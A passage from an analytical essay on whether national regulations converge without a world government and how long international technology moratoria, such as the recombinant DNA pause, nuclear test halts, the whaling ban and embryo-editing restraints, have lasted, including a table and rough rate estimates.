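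For AI-enforced institutions, the relevant evidence is whether AI systems keep the same goals through repeated retraining and in situations their designers did not foresee. Frequent failures would be a reason to doubt that anyone could use AI to lock in a set of rules. Keeping the same goals for a few years would be only weak evidence that the systems could keep them for a million.

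## Do national rules already converge without a world government?

An inventor who faces a ban at home can today choose from nearly two hundred countries. That choice helps little if most of them have the same ban, which can happen without a world government. Robin Hanson thinks it already has in many fields. In *The World Forager Elite*, a 2020 post on Overcoming Bias, he discusses J. Storrs Hall's book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, which blames changing American attitudes and regulation for killing nuclear power and holding back aircraft. Hanson asks how one country's rules could kill a technology when dozens of others could have gained by continuing it.

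Hanson's answer is that the world's regulators form one community, which takes its lead from a wider community of elites. These people talk to each other, reach a consensus and press authorities everywhere to follow it, without anyone being in command. He compares this to a band of foragers gossiping about a problem until they agree, after which anyone who holds out loses status. Regulators also have a selfish reason to conform, because people blame them far more for a failure if they acted alone. If the blame is ten times as heavy, for example, departing from the consensus is safer for a regulator only if her own rule is less than a tenth as likely to fail as the consensus rule.

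One of Hanson's examples of convergence is radio. The United States at first treated frequencies roughly as property, then nationalised them under Herbert Hoover's influence, and nearly every other country copied the change for decades. Another is human cloning, where many people expected China to defy the consensus and it didn't. In his Overcoming Bias post on world government, he adds finance, schools, telecoms and the media. Hanson doesn't count the cases in which countries adopted different rules, so it is hard to know how typical his examples are. He also concedes that great powers may have pressured other countries over nuclear power because it is so closely related to nuclear weapons.

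Hanson says that policy now varies far more over time than between places. This is the worst pattern for the fragmentation thesis, because in the ten-state example division stopped helping only when states both closed and reopened together.

### Copying what a modern state looks like

Sociologists described this kind of conformity long before Hanson. In *World Society and the Nation-State*, Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) imagine the discovery of an unknown island society. They predict that, whatever its traditions, it would soon have ministries, a census, economic statistics, a standard school system and citizens with familiar rights, because international organisations and professions already have models for all of these. They describe governments as "enactors of scripts" more than independent decision-makers.

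Part of their evidence is that women's enrolment in universities grew rapidly everywhere at about the same time, not just in rich or Western countries. But families in different countries may have had similar reasons for educating their daughters. The way countries divide schooling into stages is a better example. In the 1950s, statisticians at UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, needed comparable figures, so they reported enrolment for six years of primary school and two secondary stages of three years each. Many countries later organised their schools this way, generally without checking whether it suited them, even though nobody had claimed it was best for children.

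A country loses little by copying a school timetable, though, and it might be slower to copy a rule that made it lose an industry. Meyer and colleagues also stress that governments often adopt a policy on paper and fail to carry it out. An inventor might therefore be able to work in a country that has a ban but doesn't enforce it.

Imitation can also spread support for research. Governments adopted the national science policies that UNESCO promoted only after people came to see science as essential to national development. *Science in the Modern World Polity*, which brings together decades of work on such imitation, finds countries following the same models in many areas of policy. This convergence could lead countries everywhere to block one technology but allow another.

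### The price of selling to Europe

Companies may follow a foreign rule for the plainer reason that they want to sell things. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the European Union can set rules for much of the world without needing other countries' cooperation. Foreign companies change their products to reach European customers, and many then sell the same version everywhere because it is cheaper. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview, gives five conditions for this to happen:

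- The market is so large and rich that few global companies can afford to leave it.
- Its regulators are able to enforce complicated rules.
- Its politicians want strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Capital can.
- Companies can't make different versions for different markets, or don't find it worthwhile.

Bradford says that when all five conditions hold, "the more stringent regulator prevails". Foreign governments may then copy the rule into their own law, sometimes because local companies that already comply ask them to.

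This limits exit in a way that early modern Europe's rulers rarely could. An engineer and her investors can leave the EU, but they can't take its 450 million customers with them. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat that no American law had forbidden, largely because North American farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their grain.

The effect is weaker when a company can serve markets separately or manage without Europe altogether. Widespread adoption of a strict rule also doesn't show that the rule is good, because Bradford's theory predicts that companies will follow a bad rule just as readily if obeying it costs them less than losing the market.

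### Drug treaties and psychedelic research

A treaty binds the governments themselves. Nearly every country belongs to the three United Nations conventions on illegal drugs. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances put LSD, mescaline and psilocybin, the compound in magic mushrooms, in its strictest category. Members must forbid all use of these drugs except scientific and "very limited medical" use by authorised people in places that the government runs or has specifically approved.

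By the mid-1960s, psychiatrists had published about a thousand papers on psychedelic drugs, covering some 40,000 patients. The work almost stopped in the 1970s and recovered only slowly from the 1990s onwards. The British psychopharmacologist David Nutt has called the drug laws the worst censorship of science since the Catholic Church banned the works of Copernicus and Galileo. But Galileo's work could still be published in Leiden, while psychedelic researchers had nowhere similar to go.

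But the treaty never banned research, and the dates suggest that something else stopped the research. American trials were already declining when diplomats met in Vienna. The United States had tightened its rules for testing all new drugs in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Sandoz, the Swiss company that made LSD, withdrew its supply in the mid-1960s, and Congress banned possession in 1968. The United States didn't ratify the convention until 1980.

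Swiss policy is even harder to attribute to the treaty. The government let a few psychiatrists treat patients with LSD and MDMA from 1988 but ended these permits in 1993, three years before Switzerland joined the treaty. In 2007, when the treaty was binding on Switzerland, the government approved a new trial of LSD for people with life-threatening illnesses.

The convention probably did more to prolong the restrictions than to create them. Researchers needed special licences and secure storage, and they struggled to find a legal supplier. Companies had little reason to pay for trials of a drug they might never be able to sell. Even so, Australia has let authorised psychiatrists prescribe psilocybin and MDMA for certain conditions since July 2023, without leaving the convention. The treaty gives governments more freedom to allow medical use than most have used.

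### Radiation limits and the cost of reactors

Expert standards can spread without a treaty. A private body of specialists, now called the International Commission on Radiological Protection, has published advice on radiation since 1928. It can't compel governments to follow its recommendations, but most have written them into law. It recommends a public limit of 1 millisievert a year from sources such as nuclear plants, compared with the average of about 2.4 millisieverts a year that people receive from nature.

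The commission assumes that cancer risk rises in a straight line with dose and that no dose is entirely safe. At roughly a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, giving a million people 1 millisievert each would cause about 50 deaths (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05). Nobody could detect 50 extra deaths among the hundreds of thousands of ordinary cancer deaths in such a population, and the commission advises against using its figures this way. But the assumption implies that every reduction in dose does some good, so operators must do more than meet the legal limit. They must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and people can keep arguing about what is reasonable.

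Hanson says that strong regulation greatly raised the cost of nuclear power and curtailed its potential. The shared radiation rules were probably not the main reason. France and South Korea follow much the same advice as the United States, yet France built most of its reactors in about fifteen years, and South Korea's costs fell as it gained experience. Two reactors in the US state of Georgia were expected to cost about $14 billion but cost more than $30 billion. American regulators certified South Korea's main design in 2019, so American safety standards alone don't rule out a reactor that Koreans can build cheaply. Experienced builders and repeated use of one design seem to matter a great deal.

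However, comparing countries shows only the effects of things that differ between them. If the common radiation rules add 20% to the cost of a reactor everywhere, Korean reactors will still look cheap next to American ones, and the comparison won't reveal the extra 20%. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to reconsider both the straight-line assumption and the rule about reducing doses. If the United States abandons them and other countries don't, researchers will be able to compare countries with and without these rules.

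### Two weeks in March 2020

National rules converged much faster during COVID-19. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) tracked when 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted five nationwide measures between 15 January and 30 March 2020: school closures, workplace closures, cancellations of public events, restrictions on movement and information campaigns. Four of the five spread to about 80% of the countries within two weeks in March, although the virus had spread much further in some countries than in others.

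The study uses survival analysis, the same method that Scheffer and colleagues applied to ageing states, except that the event is now the adoption of a measure. The clock starts when a country reports its first case. The model is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βX)

Here h(t) is the rate at which a country adopts a measure on day t if it hasn't already done so, and h₀(t) is a baseline rate. X stands for the country's characteristics, such as wealth, age structure, hospital beds and COVID deaths, and the number of countries in its region that have already adopted the measure.

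Across 138 adoptions, each additional adopter in the region was associated with a 32% higher rate of adoption (95% confidence interval 13% to 54%). The effects multiply in this model, so three more adopters would correspond to a rate about 2.3 times as high. A country's own death rate predicted adoption poorly. More democratic countries acted more slowly but responded more strongly to what their neighbours did. Adoptions anywhere in the OECD also predicted adoption, though less strongly than those nearby.

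Sebhatu and colleagues conclude that governments followed each other's lead and that some may have locked down too early or too late as a result. Their data fit this conclusion, but would also be consistent with less copying. Travellers carry infections between neighbouring countries, and deaths lag weeks behind infections, so an Austrian minister who saw hospitals in northern Italy fill up had good reason to act, whatever the Italian government had decided. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare this kind of convergence to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain, which they can do without copying each other.

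Hanson also points to health authorities' sudden change of mind about the virus, which he dates to February 2020 and thinks happened without strong new evidence. The outbreak that Italy discovered late that month was surely new evidence. But bans on public events, which were among the most popular measures, support his view. Many governments had already imposed them by 16 March, when Imperial College London published a widely cited model suggesting that they would do relatively little.

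The study ends on 30 March, and the countries' policies did not stay alike. Sweden kept its primary schools open throughout, while Australia and New Zealand closed their borders and tried to keep the virus out altogether.

### The missing challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for example to test whether a vaccine protects them. Scientists had already run such trials with influenza, malaria and typhoid. Thousands of people volunteered for challenge trials in 2020, and the World Health Organization published ethical criteria for them that May. Hanson complained that countries everywhere had rejected the idea and that nobody would allow even a small experiment.

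No country ran a human challenge trial for COVID-19 in 2020. The first began in London in March 2021, when researchers gave the virus to 36 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 29. The trial aimed to find a suitable dose of the virus rather than test a vaccine. By then, several countries were already vaccinating their populations.

This absence is striking given how much harm each month of delay did, but it isn't clear evidence of imitation. Doctors in every country had the same worries about infecting people with a new disease that had no reliable treatment. Manufacturing a suitable strain took months, and ordinary vaccine trials moved quickly because so many people were catching the virus anyway. Still, it would be surprising if dozens of ethics committees had weighed all this independently and none had reached the opposite conclusion. Britain's later decision to go ahead shows that one country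 could act differently from the others, but it came too late to speed up the first vaccines.

### Where countries still disagree

Hanson's theory has trouble explaining why rich, well-connected countries have disagreed about some technologies for decades. Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina have grown genetically modified soya on a huge scale since around 2000. The EU allows its farmers to grow only one modified crop, a maize found mostly in Spain, even though European livestock eat a great deal of imported modified soya. These rules differ even though regulators on both sides of the Atlantic read the same journals and attend the same conferences.

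Mitochondrial donation replaces faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, with healthy ones from another woman's egg, so that a mother doesn't pass on a serious disease. Britain legalised it in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children. In the United States, Congress has stopped the drug regulator from considering applications for it.

Countries have diverged on cannabis even though the 1961 drug convention requires members to limit it to medical and scientific use. Uruguay legalised recreational cannabis in 2013 and Canada in 2018. The board that monitors the drug conventions objected, but both countries went ahead and remained members. Countries also differ on nuclear power. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, while China is building more reactors than any other country.

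AI laws in 2026 are converging somewhat, but not towards the strictest rule. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, with heavy obligations for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. According to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these obligations from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, confirms that the act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

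People disagree about why the EU did this. The account on eTrade for all emphasises that the infrastructure for the act wasn't ready. The World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* also cites lobbying by technology companies and an American commerce secretary who linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules. If pressure from Washington did matter, the more stringent regulator doesn't always prevail. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the change more cosmetic than real, because it bought time without fixing the overregulation she objects to.

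Countries still regulate AI differently. South Korea's general AI law, which took effect in January 2026, resembles the EU's in singling out systems with a high impact on people. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and contains no penalties. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023. In the United States, California passed a law on the safety of the largest models in September 2025, and three months later President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court. A developer who dislikes one of these systems still has real alternatives. An international agreement on AI could remove them, depending on its terms.

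Hanson is right that sovereignty doesn't guarantee variety, but he understates how much variety remains. His examples are mostly technologies that few people were demanding, like cloning, or emergencies in which nobody had time to think. When an industry, a large group of patients or millions of consumers have wanted something, at least one capable government has usually allowed it.

### Is one dissenting country enough?

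The answer depends a great deal on what the technology costs to develop. In 2016 a New York doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy after mitochondrial donation. He had carried out the transfer in Mexico because American rules blocked it and Mexico had no law against it. He needed a clinic, a few skilled colleagues and a couple willing to travel. One small country is enough for a procedure like this, as one small Dutch city was enough for publishing a book.

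A new medicine is different. Suppose it costs $1 billion to develop, 1% of people need it, and the company earns $1,000 from each patient. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. A country of 5 million people would bring in $50 million, a twentieth of the cost. A country of 300 million would bring in $3 billion. If only the small country allows the medicine, nobody will develop it.

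A dissenting country may also need its customers' permission. Although Argentina is a major farming country, when it approved a drought-tolerant genetically modified wheat in 2020, it barred farmers from selling the wheat until Brazil, its largest wheat customer, agreed to import it. Brazil approved flour made from the wheat the following year.

Small countries are also easier to intimidate. In 2001 a commission appointed by Jamaica's government recommended decriminalising personal use of cannabis. The American embassy objected, and Jamaica waited until 2015, by which time several American states had legalised the drug. Canada, a much richer country and a close American ally, met no comparable obstacle when it legalised cannabis in 2018. Uruguay is an exception, since it has only about 3.5 million people and acted before either of them. But American banking rules made its banks reluctant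 to serve pharmacies that sold legal cannabis, and some pharmacies stopped selling it.

The number of countries is therefore a misleading measure of the exit option. Two hundred states that share one consensus offer less protection than five large ones that disagree. A country that can pay for an expensive technology, buy enough of it and ignore foreign complaints protects innovation more than many countries that can't. Perhaps only the United States, China, the EU acting together, and possibly India or Japan can do all three, so the real world looks more like Mokyr's few large "villages" than like the ten independent states of the example.

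### Good rules and copied rules

Countries may share a rule because it is a good one. Nearly all of them have banned lead in petrol, and few people would want a country to allow it just to preserve an exit option. Convergence is a problem for innovation when countries copy a rule that doesn't work, or keep one that has stopped working.

Political scientists distinguish several ways one government's choice can influence another's. As Maggetti and Gilardi define them, *learning* means a government responds to the results of a policy elsewhere. *Emulation* means it adopts whatever its peers consider appropriate, whether or not it works. As a policy becomes respectable, the burden of proof shifts from its supporters to its opponents. *Competition* means a government reacts to rivals for resources such as investment, for example by cutting taxes.

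Researchers often fail to distinguish learning from emulation. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012. Ten of the analyses used geographical closeness as a sign of learning, and eleven used it as a sign of emulation, so the same map could support either conclusion. A count of earlier adopters has a similar weakness. Sebhatu and colleagues combined the two measures by counting earlier adopters nearby. This can suggest that countries influenced each other, but not whether they did so through learning or emulation, a question the researchers leave to later work.

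To separate the two, researchers would need to measure how well a policy worked for the countries that adopted it first. They could then estimate something like this:

log(rate of adoption) = a + b × (number of earlier adopters) + c × (success of earlier adopters) + d × (local need)

If governments learn, c should be clearly positive and b close to zero once the other terms are in the equation, whereas emulation should make b positive and c close to zero. Craig Volden's study of American states, which Maggetti and Gilardi cite, came close to this. It found that states were more likely to copy a children's health insurance programme that had raised the number of insured children while keeping costs low.

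Policymakers need to judge success by the right measure when they learn from other governments. Gilardi found in earlier work that they were sometimes more likely to copy a policy if it had helped the governments that adopted it win re-election. This counts as learning, but it could spread a popular ban that does nothing for public health.

Timing can also help distinguish learning from emulation. Australia legalised mitochondrial donation in 2022, before Britain had announced any births from the technique. Australian legislators could study how Britain regulated it, but they could not yet check the health of British children born through it. The lifting of a rule is just as informative as its adoption. If a ban fails badly in the countries that tried it first, governments that learn should start dropping it, while governments that emulate should wait until respectable countries have done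 so.

None of this works when every country imposes the same ban at the start and keeps it. Without results from elsewhere, even a government that wants to learn can't estimate c. A single country that allowed a trial would provide some results, even if that country were far too small to support an industry.

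## How long have international technology moratoria lasted?

How much harm a worldwide ban does depends largely on how long it lasts.

The table below lists seventeen international halts. A halt qualified if several countries accepted an agreement to stop using or developing a technology, or to stop a technical activity such as whaling. The agreement could be a treaty, a vote or a letter from scientists, and didn't have to be binding. The table excludes national measures, such as the American pause from 2014 to 2017 in funding for experiments that make certain viruses more dangerous.

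| What stopped | Start | Intended end | End or present status | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping weapons from balloons (first declaration) | 1900 | September 1905 | Ended September 1905 | The five-year term ran out |
| Dropping weapons from balloons (second declaration) | 1909 | Close of a third peace conference | Formally in force | The conference never met, and air forces ignored the ban |
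| All nuclear tests | 1958 | One year | Ended September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Nuclear tests above ground, under water and in space | 1963 | None | In force | Testing moved underground |
| Large missile defences (ABM Treaty) | 1972 | None | Ended June 2002 | The United States withdrew to build wider defences |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | A meeting in early 1975 | Ended February 1975 | Scientists agreed on safeguards |
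| Biological weapons | 1975 | None | In force | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Commercial whaling | 1986 | Review by 1990 | In force | Norway, Iceland and Japan resumed whaling |
| Growing human embryos beyond 14 days | 1990 | None | Partly relaxed | The main stem cell society dropped its blanket ban in 2021, but national laws remain |
| All nuclear tests (second halt) | 1996 | None | Mostly observed | The treaty has never entered into force |
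| Antarctic mining | 1998 | None | In force | Nobody has mined there |
| Cloning people | 1998 | None | Observed | No confirmed births |
| EU approval of new genetically modified crops | 1998 | New rules on labelling and tracing | Ended May 2004 | The EU passed the rules, and exporting countries complained |
| Sterile seeds | 2000 | Adequate scientific data | Never withdrawn | No company sells them |
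| Large-scale geoengineering | 2010 | Adequate scientific basis | Never withdrawn | Small experiments remain allowed |
| Making bird flu more transmissible | January 2012 | 60 days | Ended January 2013 | Governments reviewed their safety rules |
| Births from edited embryos | 2015 | Evidence of safety and broad public agreement | Mostly observed | One scientist is known to have broken it |

Some entries are borderline. The ABM Treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and it allowed each a small missile defense system. The 14-day limit began as expert advice that several countries wrote into law, and the date listed, 1990, is the year of Britain's act. The Convention on Biological Diversity's decisions on sterile seeds (seeds that grow into crops whose own seeds won't germinate) and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) are non-binding requests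 from its members.

The balloon declarations show that the dates in a table can be a poor guide to how long a moratorium restrained anyone. The first declaration applied only in wars between countries that had accepted it, according to ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years*. Aircraft improved while it was in force, and the great powers became less willing to renounce them. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the second declaration, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907* (1907). Italy, which had not joined it, dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911. The second declaration is still formally in force, although both Britain and the United States bombed cities during the world wars.

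### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine genes from a monkey virus with genes from bacteria, and planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the *E. coli* step. Within two years, other researchers had found an easy way to join DNA from different organisms, and the safety of such experiments became an urgent question for the whole field.

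In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), one kind gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The committee also asked for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the halt.

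About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were, and as Fredrickson points out, the forbidden experiments were the ones most likely to provide the answer. Many moratoria have this problem. Waiting for proof of safety might have prolonged the pause indefinitely. On the last morning, the scientists voted that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped to call the halt and now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions.

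The pause lasted seven months, but the restrictions lasted longer. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. The strictest level required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Scientists learned from experience that the dangers were small, and the rules from Asilomar were substantially relaxed only at the end of 1978.

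*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at an earlier meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale warned that safety precautions would use up grant money and delay the control of cancer. But the delay to useful products seems to have been short. Researchers made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and it was on sale by 1982.

This halt probably ended quickly because the people who had called it wanted to do the experiments themselves. They also had the authority to end it and a set date to meet. No foreign laboratory had to defy them before the work could resume. It is a good example of a field that closed and reopened without outside pressure, although the closure lasted less than a year.

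### Nuclear tests

The first halt to nuclear testing also began with a short deadline, but the countries that observed it were preparing for war with each other. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and the fallout frightened people around the world. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year, starting on 31 October, if the other two did the same. All three countries hurried to finish their tests before the deadline, but the Soviet Union missed it. A week later, Eisenhower complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet Union was still testing, but he kept the American halt in place.

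Negotiators in Geneva tried to turn the halt into a permanent treaty, but they couldn't agree on inspections. Experts had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Smaller explosions could look like earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

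Time magazine reported that Eisenhower extended the one-year halt by two months over the objections of his Defense Department. The halt then continued without a firm deadline until 1 September 1961, when Khrushchev, under pressure from his military, resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin. Burr and Montford (2003) report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The halt lasted almost three years, and the burst of testing afterwards made up for some of the delay.

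The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 succeeded because it banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Underground tests were still allowed, so nobody needed to inspect Soviet territory. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, though France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to slow the development of weapons, because the superpowers routinely tested underground instead.

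A more complete halt came after the Cold War. The United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing* dates the last Soviet test to 1990, the last British one to 1991 and the last American one to 1992, while France and China continued until 1996. That year countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested between 2006 and 2017. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 2,056 tests in total, very few of them after 1996.

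This halt is now in some danger. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says that 188 countries have signed the treaty, but it can't enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including the United States. Until then there can be no short-notice inspections, and very small tests might escape detection. The American government accuses China and Russia of carrying out such tests, which both countries deny. The seismic evidence about one alleged Chinese test in 2020 is inconclusive. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief warned in August 2026 that any new test could lead to more tests and an arms race.

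Even a moratorium that has lasted thirty years could therefore end in a few weeks. Each government holds back partly because it expects the others to, which is why one country's resumption in 1961 led so quickly to another's.

### Whaling

In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, rejected the idea and preferred to set separate limits for each species and stock. From 1979 onwards, many countries that had never hunted whales joined the Commission to protect them, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*. In 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1986 season.

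The International Whaling Commission intended its whaling moratorium to be temporary. It promised to assess the whale stocks by 1990 and then consider other catch limits. The Commission's *The 'moratorium'* still calls it a "pause" and gives two reasons for it. Scientists were too uncertain about the stocks to recommend safe catches, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

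The Commission's scientists then spent years developing a cautious method for calculating catches. When the Commission refused to adopt the method in 1993, the chairman of its scientific committee resigned. The Commission accepted the method a year later but has never used it to allow a commercial hunt. By then, opponents of whaling had other reasons to continue the ban. An account published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization mentions the growth of whale-watching, the belief that whaling is cruel, and doubts that anyone could enforce catch limits.

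Countries that wanted to hunt whales found ways around the International Whaling Commission's moratorium. Norway had objected to it, so it wasn't bound by it, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed in 2006. Japan left in 2019 and now hunts in its own waters, though it has stopped whaling in the Antarctic. But Statista's *whaling no end in sight* reports that the number of whales killed fell 82%, from 6,718 in 1986 to 1,213 in 2023. Countries outside the Commission caught 294 of the whales killed in 2023.

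The whaling moratorium is often cited as an example of ossification, but it seemed ossified only in 2006, not in 2018. A rule ossifies when it outlasts its original reasons because it has become too difficult to change. In 2006, members of the International Whaling Commission voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but they would have needed three quarters of the votes to lift it. In 2018, a clear majority voted to keep it, which suggests that most members would choose the rule again, even if for different reasons.

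### Editing human embryos

Scientists began calling for a halt to heritable genome editing in 2015, soon after CRISPR had made editing DNA much easier. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the change on to its own children, unlike an adult whose blood cells are edited. *Trust in Science* notes that, much as with recombinant DNA, researchers talked privately, published a call for restraint in a journal, and then held a large conference.

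The organisers of a conference on human gene editing, held in Washington in December 2015, said it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until there was evidence of safety and broad agreement in society. They did not set a date for deciding whether society agreed. Laboratory research on embryos could continue, and Britain licensed some of it in 2016.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Their father carried the virus, but doctors could already prevent a father from infecting his children by washing the sperm. A third edited child was born the following year. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

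His experiment seems to have strengthened the halt. In 2019 a group of prominent scientists proposed a formal moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments never adopted it, but by 2020 at least 70 countries prohibited the procedure and none explicitly permitted it. The organisers of another international conference, in London in 2023, said the procedure remained unacceptable. In 2025 several professional societies called for a ten-year moratorium, around the time American start-ups began raising money for research towards edited babies.

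Ten years is not long for such a difficult technology, and the safety concern remains. Editing can make unintended changes, and a mistake in an embryo may affect every cell in the child's body. But while the scientists at Asilomar only had to persuade each other, the demand for broad agreement on embryo editing could postpone a decision indefinitely, because people may never agree and nobody has said how much agreement would be enough.

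### Barnett's two kinds of moratorium

Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that moratoria seem either to end quickly or to become indefinite bans. His examples of the first kind include the moratorium on recombinant DNA and the American pause in funding for dangerous virus research. His examples of the second are human cloning, heritable genome editing and the 1958 halt to nuclear testing. He says the testing halt became law in the 1963 treaty.

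The nuclear example is wrong. The 1958 testing halt also covered underground tests, and it collapsed two years before the treaty. The superpowers then tested rapidly before agreeing to a narrower ban. A moratorium can therefore fail and return in another form, which neither of Barnett's types allows for.

Barnett's two types describe most, but not all, of the seventeen halts in the table. The halts on recombinant DNA and bird flu research ended within about a year. Eleven others are still in place, at least on paper. The remaining four lasted between three and thirty years: the first test moratorium, the first balloon declaration, the EU's halt on genetically modified crops, and the ABM Treaty.

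The EU's halt is the most interesting of these for the fragmentation thesis. In 1999 several European governments announced that they would block new genetically modified crops until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing them. The EU passed those rules in 2003. That same year, the United States, Canada and Argentina, which already grew modified crops and wanted to sell them, complained to the World Trade Organization. The EU approved a modified sweetcorn for import in 2004. Nobody can be sure how much the complaint mattered, but under a world government with the same ban, there would have been no foreign countries to bring it.

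The table also allows a rough estimate of how a halt's chance of ending changes with age. This estimate excludes the second balloon declaration, which everyone ignored. During their first six years, the other sixteen halts lasted a combined 80 years or so, and five of them ended, a rate of roughly 6% a year. After their first six years, they have lasted a combined total of nearly 300 years, and only the ABM Treaty has ended, a rate of roughly 0.3% a year.

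| Age of the halt | Combined years | Endings | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years | About 80 | 5 | About 6% |
| After six years | Nearly 300 | 1 | About 0.3% |

These figures support a weaker version of Barnett's claim: a moratorium that survives its early years usually lasts a long time. Scheffer and colleagues found the opposite pattern for old states, which became more likely to end as they aged. But one more late ending would double the second rate, and the six-year cutoff is arbitrary. If the EU's halt had lasted six months longer, it would have counted as a late ending.

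Old moratoria might last because moratoria become harder to change with age, or because the weak ones fail early, leaving those that always had strong support. Only the first would be ossification, and the figures don't show which explanation is correct.

A ban that has lasted for decades can still end. The ABM Treaty was 29 years old in the summer of 2001 and looked indefinite, but that December the American government gave six months' notice that it would leave.

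Barnett is right to warn that temporary measures can outlast their purpose. Ten of the seventeen halts had an intended end or a condition for ending, and five of those remain formally in place. Who decides when a halt ends seems to matter a great deal. The researchers who stopped work on recombinant DNA and bird flu were impatient to start again, and they helped decide when to do so. Most governments that vote on whaling have no whalers, so they lose nothing by continuing the ban. Similarly, very few voters would use embryo editing, so most lose little if it stays banned. Mokyr feared that small groups of losers would block inventions that benefit everyone a little, but the danger in these cases, if there is one, comes from majorities with no reason to care about what a small group has lost.

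### Missing cases and bans that changed nothing

The table probably makes moratoria look more durable than they are, because people remember bans that lasted for decades or collapsed dramatically and forget short ones, such as a scientific committee's request for restraint that everyone ignored within a year. If the table is missing ten such cases, its rate of endings in the early years is much too low.

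A ban can also last for decades on paper while a government breaks it. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in effect since 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union helped draft it, then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. For much of its history, the Convention therefore restrained the governments that obeyed it while creating a false sense of security about the Soviet Union. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

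Other activities would probably have stopped anyway. Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, a year before the international decision against them. Nobody has found minerals in Antarctica that would clearly cover the cost of mining under the ice. The ABM Treaty allowed the United States to defend one site, but Congress voted in 1975 to shut down the defense system there because it cost too much and offered little protection. Cloning animals often fails or produces sick offspring, so few doctors would want to try it on people even if the law allowed it.

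The 14-day limit on growing embryos didn't prevent any experiments for its first 25 years, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long. Two teams came close for the first time in 2016 and stopped at about 13 days to stay within the limit. Counting from 1990 therefore greatly overstates how long the rule has held back research.

### What the bans held back

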